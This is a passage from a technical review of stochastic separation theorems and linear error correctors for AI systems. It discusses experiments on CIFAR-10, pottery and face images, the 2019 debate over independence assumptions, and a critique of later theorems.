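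### Known errors and new ones

The theorems are about errors that someone has already found, but a useful corrector should also catch new ones. In the example with 100 dimensions and r = 0.75, the cap around an error has less than 10⁻¹⁸ of the ball's volume. Correct decisions are therefore very unlikely to fall in it, but so is a new error from the same uniform distribution. The corrector can generalise only if errors come in clusters, so that a new error is likely to fall near an earlier one.

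In their 2021 paper, Gorban and colleagues assume that data have clusters. They replace each point with a small ball and show that a hyperplane can separate one ball from many others. For balls of radius 0.1 in 100 dimensions, separation is guaranteed with 99% probability for about 93,000 balls, provided their centres are not spread too unevenly. In practice, a "multi-corrector" computes a separate discriminant for each cluster and uses the nearest cluster's discriminant for each new case.

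They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Their network, trained on nine of the ten classes, classified 84% of the training images and 73% of the test images correctly. A multi-corrector with ten clusters and 20 principal components learned from the training errors and then predicted errors on the unseen test images. Its sensitivity and specificity were both about 70%, meaning that it caught about 70% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 30% of the correct answers. On the 9,000 test images, it caught about 1,700 errors and raised nearly 2,000 false alarms, so a flagged answer was slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The corrector did generalise to new images, but its accuracy was far from the near certainty in the theorems. Building a multi-corrector of the same size to recognise the tenth class took 1.32 seconds, compared with about ten hours to train the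 network.

More dimensions did not always help. When Gorban and colleagues used 300 components and 300 clusters to learn the tenth class, performance collapsed because each discriminant had to estimate its weights in 300 dimensions from only about 170 images. Although a separating hyperplane is more likely to exist in high dimension, a good one is harder to estimate from few examples.

Separating whole classes of objects is a different problem. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, notes that theorems about points within one dataset do not apply directly to two distinct real datasets. Zhang proves a theorem for two classes that have different means and a total variance that stays bounded as the dimension grows. Each class then becomes narrower when projected onto a random direction. But the projected gap between fixed means shrinks at the same rate, so the theorem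 depends heavily on its extra condition about the direction of projection.

More recent work on correctors does not rely on high dimension. Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, describe a corrector that accepts or rejects each answer, so that the system can abstain or pass the case to a person. It gives every case a score and sets the threshold to reject a chosen share of the known errors. An inequality that holds for any distribution then limits how much smaller that share can be among new errors. With 1,562 known errors and a threshold that rejects 96% of them, the corrector will reject a new error with probability at least 91%. The guaranteed minimum falls to 54% with 45 known errors and a threshold that rejects 78% of them.

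Tyukin and colleagues tested the corrector on photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a network had to assign to five types of vessel. The network alone was right on about 42% of 887 test images. The corrector, using only 14 principal components, rejected 730 of the network's answers, and 108 of the 157 it accepted (69%) were right. It rejected about 90% of the wrong answers, but also about 70% of the correct ones. For two of the vessel types, it let through a larger share of errors than the theoretical limit (58% against 39%, and 73% against 46%). Tyukin and colleagues attributed this to the small number of test errors for those types, 12 and 15. But because they were short of labelled images, they had also used the same ones to choose the scores and to set the thresholds, which violates the theorem's conditions. A companion paper, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (2024),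 gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of errors in the corrected system as a whole.

Other researchers have looked for ways to fix errors without retraining. *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025) describes a system in which the user corrects a wrong label and the device updates its stored prototypes without changing the network.

Many AI systems change their answer after a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice. In their 2021 paper, Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues suggest that the same geometry makes this weakness typical of systems that work with compact patterns in very many dimensions. There, a tiny shift in almost any direction is enough to separate one pattern from another, so it can also move an input away from everything the system has learned to recognise.

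## Whether real data meet the conditions, and how researchers responded

The separation theorems apply only to data that really are high-dimensional, and data with many coordinates may not be. In the conclusion of their 2018 paper, Gorban and Tyukin call it naive to equate the dimension of data with the number of coordinates. They use the intrinsic dimension instead, which is the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

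Their example is a set of fluorescence diagrams from a test for toxic chemicals, with 62 data points and about 520,000 coordinates. Any 62 points lie in a flat subspace of at most 61 dimensions. With so few points, a hyperplane can almost always separate any one of them from the rest, but this is also true of 62 points of noise, and the separation doesn't help to classify a new point. Gorban and his co-authors on that study described each point by its correlations with the other points, which reduced the table to 62 columns, and then looked for the directions of greatest variation. They found an intrinsic dimension of 4 or 5.

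Gorban and Tyukin also give a rule of thumb. If about 100 dimensions or more remain after reduction and whitening, and there are no more than about a million points, they expect the theorems to work with probability above 99%. They do not derive these figures, but they are about right for Gaussian data. For two independent standard normal points x and y in n dimensions, the probability that y lies beyond the hyperplane through x perpendicular to x is at most ½ · 2^(−n/2). A million points form about 10¹² ordered pairs, so in 100 dimensions the chance that this happens for any pair is below 0.05%, and 92 dimensions are enough to keep it below 1%.

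Other distributions may need many more dimensions. Gorban and Tyukin concede that a rigorous proof needs further assumptions about the distribution, and that there is "practically no chance" of checking those assumptions beforehand. They conclude that engineers must validate the whole system afterwards. The rule is still a good reason to try a linear corrector.

For data with fewer than about 10 dimensions, they recommend nonlinear methods, such as fitting a branching curve through the points. They call the range in between a "no man's land", for which they knew of no efficient method with a theoretical justification. The face data discussed below fall in this range.

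### The objection about independence

The fullest published discussion of these ideas appeared in 2019, when *Physics of Life Reviews* printed the review in which Gorban and colleagues applied the separation theorems to single neurons, along with nine comments and a reply. Barrio (2019), in *"Brainland" vs. "flatland"*, cites the 2018 paper for the idea that some problems become easier as the dimension rises, but mainly discusses how researchers move between the high-dimensional activity of a whole brain and small models of a few neurons.

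Kůrková raised the main objection, which is that Lévy's lemma assumes a uniform distribution and learning theory usually assumes i.i.d. data, but real tasks often satisfy neither assumption. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had made a similar point to Gorban privately. *Symphony of high-dimensional brain*, the reply by Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2019), reports that Hinton contrasted the random distributions of the theory with the "extremely non-random" ones in real data.

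The theorems make two separate assumptions about independence. The theorem for a cube assumes that the coordinates of a single point are independent of one another, which is not true of neighbouring pixels in a photograph. The early theorems also assume that the points themselves are independent, but successive frames of a video are not. Kůrková calls independence a strong assumption and gives the example of "naive Bayes" models, which treat coordinates as independent. Hinton's remark, as Gorban and colleagues record it in their 2018 paper on correctors, was about the points, since the ones we care about seem to come from different distributions. Kůrková did not think the objection fatal. She noted that some forms of concentration hold for more general distributions and for dependent data, and she had recently proved such results with Marcello Sanguineti.

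### The reply: small sets must not be too probable

Gorban and colleagues acknowledged the gap between theory and practice, but answered that separation mainly requires that sets of small volume not have a high probability. It does not require independence or uniformity.

The simplest version of this argument is in the 2018 paper on correctors. Fisher's discriminant with threshold α fails to separate a point x from another point y only if x lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to y/α. If all the points are in the unit ball, this excluded ball has at most (1/(2α))ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. For N other points, the total excluded volume is at most N times this bound, regardless of where they are or how they depend on one another. The only requirement is that x is unlikely to land in the excluded volume.

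The density of x may therefore be up to C/rⁿ times the uniform density in some places, where C is a constant and r is greater than 1/(2α). Then x is separable with probability above 1 − θ from any set of fewer than θ(2rα)ⁿ/C points. With n = 100, α = r = 0.8 and C = 1, x has a 99% chance of being separable from any 500 million points, even if its density is in places almost 5 billion times the uniform one. The condition allows less clustering than this factor suggests. Points spread evenly over a ball with 80% of the radius already have that density, because the smaller ball has so little volume.

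Gorban and colleagues call their more general condition "smeared absolute continuity", or SmAC. Ordinary absolute continuity means that a set of zero volume has zero probability. SmAC involves three constants, A > 0, B between 0 and 1, and C > 0, which must not depend on the dimension n or the number of points. For any convex set S whose volume is at most Aⁿ times that of the unit ball, each point, given the positions of all the others, must have a probability of at least 1 − CBⁿ of lying inside the ball but outside S.

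The condition is about convex sets because a point is inseparable from the others exactly when it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed in 1988 that in high dimensions even exponentially many points can have a hull with a tiny volume. The hull is then one of the small sets in the definition, so the point is unlikely to be inside it. The theorem is still stated for i.i.d. points, but the proof needs only the SmAC condition. The theorem also answers Donoho and Tanner's 2009 question about which distributions besides the Gaussian make random points separable.

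This more general theorem covers far fewer points. The set can have at most abⁿ points, where b is never more than 1.05 and a is a small constant. In 100 dimensions, the original theorem covers 700 million points in a ball, while the SmAC theorem guarantees nothing. The SmAC theorem can cover a million points only above 380 dimensions. It also shows only that some separating hyperplane exists, which may not be the one Fisher's formula gives.

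For Fisher's discriminant, Gorban and colleagues proved a separate theorem about log-concave distributions, those whose density has a concave logarithm. Such a density has a single peak or plateau and falls off at least exponentially in every direction. The class includes Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies. After whitening, the number of points the theorem allows grows at least as fast as c^√n for some constant c above 1. It grows exponentially in n if the logarithm of the density curves downwards strongly enough everywhere. The theorem does not cover data in several well-separated clusters, because their density has several peaks.

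### Does the reply answer the objection?

The proofs no longer need independence or uniformity, and SmAC allows far more distributions than the old conditions did. But whether a particular dataset satisfies SmAC remains an open question, and it may be even harder to answer than before. SmAC is a condition on a family of distributions as n grows. For any single n, it holds trivially if C is large enough, but then the guarantee is empty too. To get useful constants, an engineer would have to bound the probability of every small convex set in a space of 100 or more dimensions, and no realistic sample is large enough for that.

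Dependence between points can also violate the condition. Each frame of a video is very likely to be close to the one before it, so a small ball around one frame has a high probability of containing the next. Gorban and colleagues proved a theorem for data clustered in this way. They start with M points placed anywhere in a ball of radius 1 − ε, even all on one line, and move each to a random position within a distance ε. With high probability, every point is then separable from the rest, and M can grow exponentially with the dimension n. For a million points and ε = 0.2, their formula gives a probability of at least 99% once the dimension reaches about 6,200.

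The random displacements make these points separable. Each point's hyperplane is perpendicular to that point's displacement from its starting position. If the displacement is camera noise, the hyperplane identifies an error by the noise in one picture, and the noise will be different when the same error appears in the next frame. The theorem shows that clusters need not prevent separation, but this kind of separation would not help a corrector catch new errors. For data with pronounced clusters, Gorban and colleagues prefer a separate discriminant for each cluster, as in the multi-corrector.

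The condition is not necessary either. A line can cut off any point on a circle, although a circle is one-dimensional and has no area. This separation is fragile because neighbouring points may be very close to the line. A threshold α below 1 requires some margin, and with α = 0.9 no more than 13 points on a circle can all be separable from one another. Measuring how often separation fails at a given threshold is therefore more informative in practice.

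### Measuring separability in real data

Gorban and colleagues did this for 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. A neural network called FaceNet had turned each photograph into 128 numbers, which they reduced to 57 principal components, whitened and scaled to unit length. With α = 0.8, 3,826 photographs (29%) were inseparable from at least one other. If the photographs had been spread evenly over a sphere in 57 dimensions, almost certainly none would have been inseparable. Only 37 photographs were inseparable from a picture of someone else. The rest were inseparable only from other pictures of the same person, which FaceNet is designed to place close together.

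The results also give an estimate of intrinsic dimension. For points spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, the probability that one point is not separable from another is approximately

p ≈ (1 − α²)^((n−1)/2) / (α√(2π(n − 2))).

Putting the observed failure rate into this formula and solving for n gives the dimension of the sphere that would have the same rate. For the faces, this dimension was about 16 with α = 0.8 and 14 with α = 0.9. When only failures between different people were counted, it was about 27 and 19. Because this dimension depends on the threshold, no single sphere matches the faces well, and Gorban and colleagues attribute the mismatch to clusters. At α = 0.99, the remaining failures included two pairs of identical pictures that the database had mistakenly labelled as different people.

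Luca Albergante, Jonathan Bac and Andrei Zinovyev developed this idea into a general method in *Estimating the effective dimension of large biological datasets using Fisher separability analysis* (2019). According to Zhang, the method matches the best existing ones on standard and biological datasets and handles noise well. Gorban and colleagues report that it has helped researchers explore hard-to-analyse data on mutations and on gene activity in single cells.

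A dimension measured this way can't explain why data are separable, because it is a measure of separability. But it provides the after-the-fact check that the 2018 paper calls for, and it is better evidence about a dataset than the number of coordinates or principal components. Someone who applied the theorem for a ball to the face data, using its 57 principal components as the dimension, would be far too confident that the points are separable.

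### Treating the low-dimensional part separately

For data that fail the condition, Gorban and colleagues propose in their reply to extract the sets that have small volume and high probability, and to study them with nonlinear methods. The separation theorems should apply to the remaining data, so Fisher's discriminant can handle them. They call this a complementarity principle and trace it to the 2018 paper.

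The two versions, however, divide the data differently. The 2018 paper suggests extracting a low-dimensional structure and treating the residuals as high-dimensional, which would naturally split each data point into a part that the structure explains and a remainder. The 2019 reply divides the data space, so that some points fall in the low-dimensional part and others in the rest. This difference matters for correcting errors, because the theorems guarantee nothing about an error in the low-dimensional part, even if the rest of the data meet their conditions. The claim that the rest will meet those conditions is also nearly true by definition, since the procedure removes whatever would violate them. The proposal is a sensible working method, but neither paper proves that a practical algorithm can find the right division from a finite sample.

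### Other responses in 2019

Some other comments interpreted the blessing of dimensionality differently. Kreiman (2019), in *It's a small dimensional world after all*, takes it to mean that the coordinates of high-dimensional data are often correlated, so a few dimensions capture most of the variation. This would explain why neuroscientists have learned so much by recording a handful of neurons out of hundreds of millions. But the separation theorems require nearly the opposite, data that vary in many directions. In their reply, Gorban and colleagues connect the two ideas through random projections, which rely on concentration of measure, and accept that the brain's world may be low-dimensional. If it is, the theorems will be much less useful for explaining why single neurons are so selective.

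Arturo Tozzi and James Peters explained the blessing with a theorem from topology. Gorban and colleagues replied that topological results hold under any continuous distortion of the space, whereas the concentration arguments hold under rotations but fail under most other distortions. So whether data are linearly separable depends on both the objects and the features used to describe them.

Van Leeuwen's *The reasonable ineffectiveness of biological brains in applying the principles of high-dimensional cybernetics* (2019) rejected the comparison with the brain altogether. By Gorban and colleagues' account, van Leeuwen argued that the brain, unlike a legacy AI system, constantly updates itself and generates predictions, and that models of separate neurons neglect the electrical fields through which neurons also interact. Gorban and colleagues replied that every model leaves something out and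 that simple ones are still useful, but they agreed that neuroscience needs a new conceptual basis. The dispute is about neurons and does not affect the theorems. Kreinovich's *The heresy of unheard-of simplicity* (2019) was more sympathetic. Its title is a phrase of Boris Pasternak's that Gorban and colleagues had often quoted to one another while writing the review.

### Later theorems

Later work has partly made up for the weak numbers. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2021), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, give explicit bounds in place of unspecified constants. One of their results covers whitened distributions whose log-density curves downwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, where γ is 1 for a standard normal distribution. It holds when the dimension n exceeds (1 + 2α²)/(γα²). For a standard normal distribution and α = 0.8, that means four dimensions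 or more, although the guarantee is weak in so few dimensions. They also point out that the proof uses the strong curvature only to obtain one inequality, so the result holds for any whitened log-concave distribution that satisfies that inequality. Zhang adds that the paper extends the theorems to mixtures and to clustered data whose points are not independent. Engineers can therefore calculate a guarantee for many more distributions, but they still have to know which distribution their data follow.

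Zhang's own theorem about two whole classes, from August 2026, starts from the idea that pictures of one kind of object lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, which is a more realistic model than a uniform ball. But the theorem assumes that the coordinates within each class are independent, which is generally false on a curved surface. It also requires the total variance to stay bounded as the dimension n grows, which rules out whitened data, because each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the total is therefore n.

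Zhang's assumptions are also too weak for the conclusion. Suppose two classes have normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1 in that coordinate and almost no variation in the others. They have independent coordinates, different means and bounded total variance. But any projection that distinguishes the means will put a random pair, one from each class, in the wrong order at least 24% of the time, however many coordinates there are. The proof wrongly treats the shrinking gap between the projected means as fixed. Repairing the theorem would require assuming that the classes vary little in the direction in which their means differ, which is much of what the theorem was supposed to establish.
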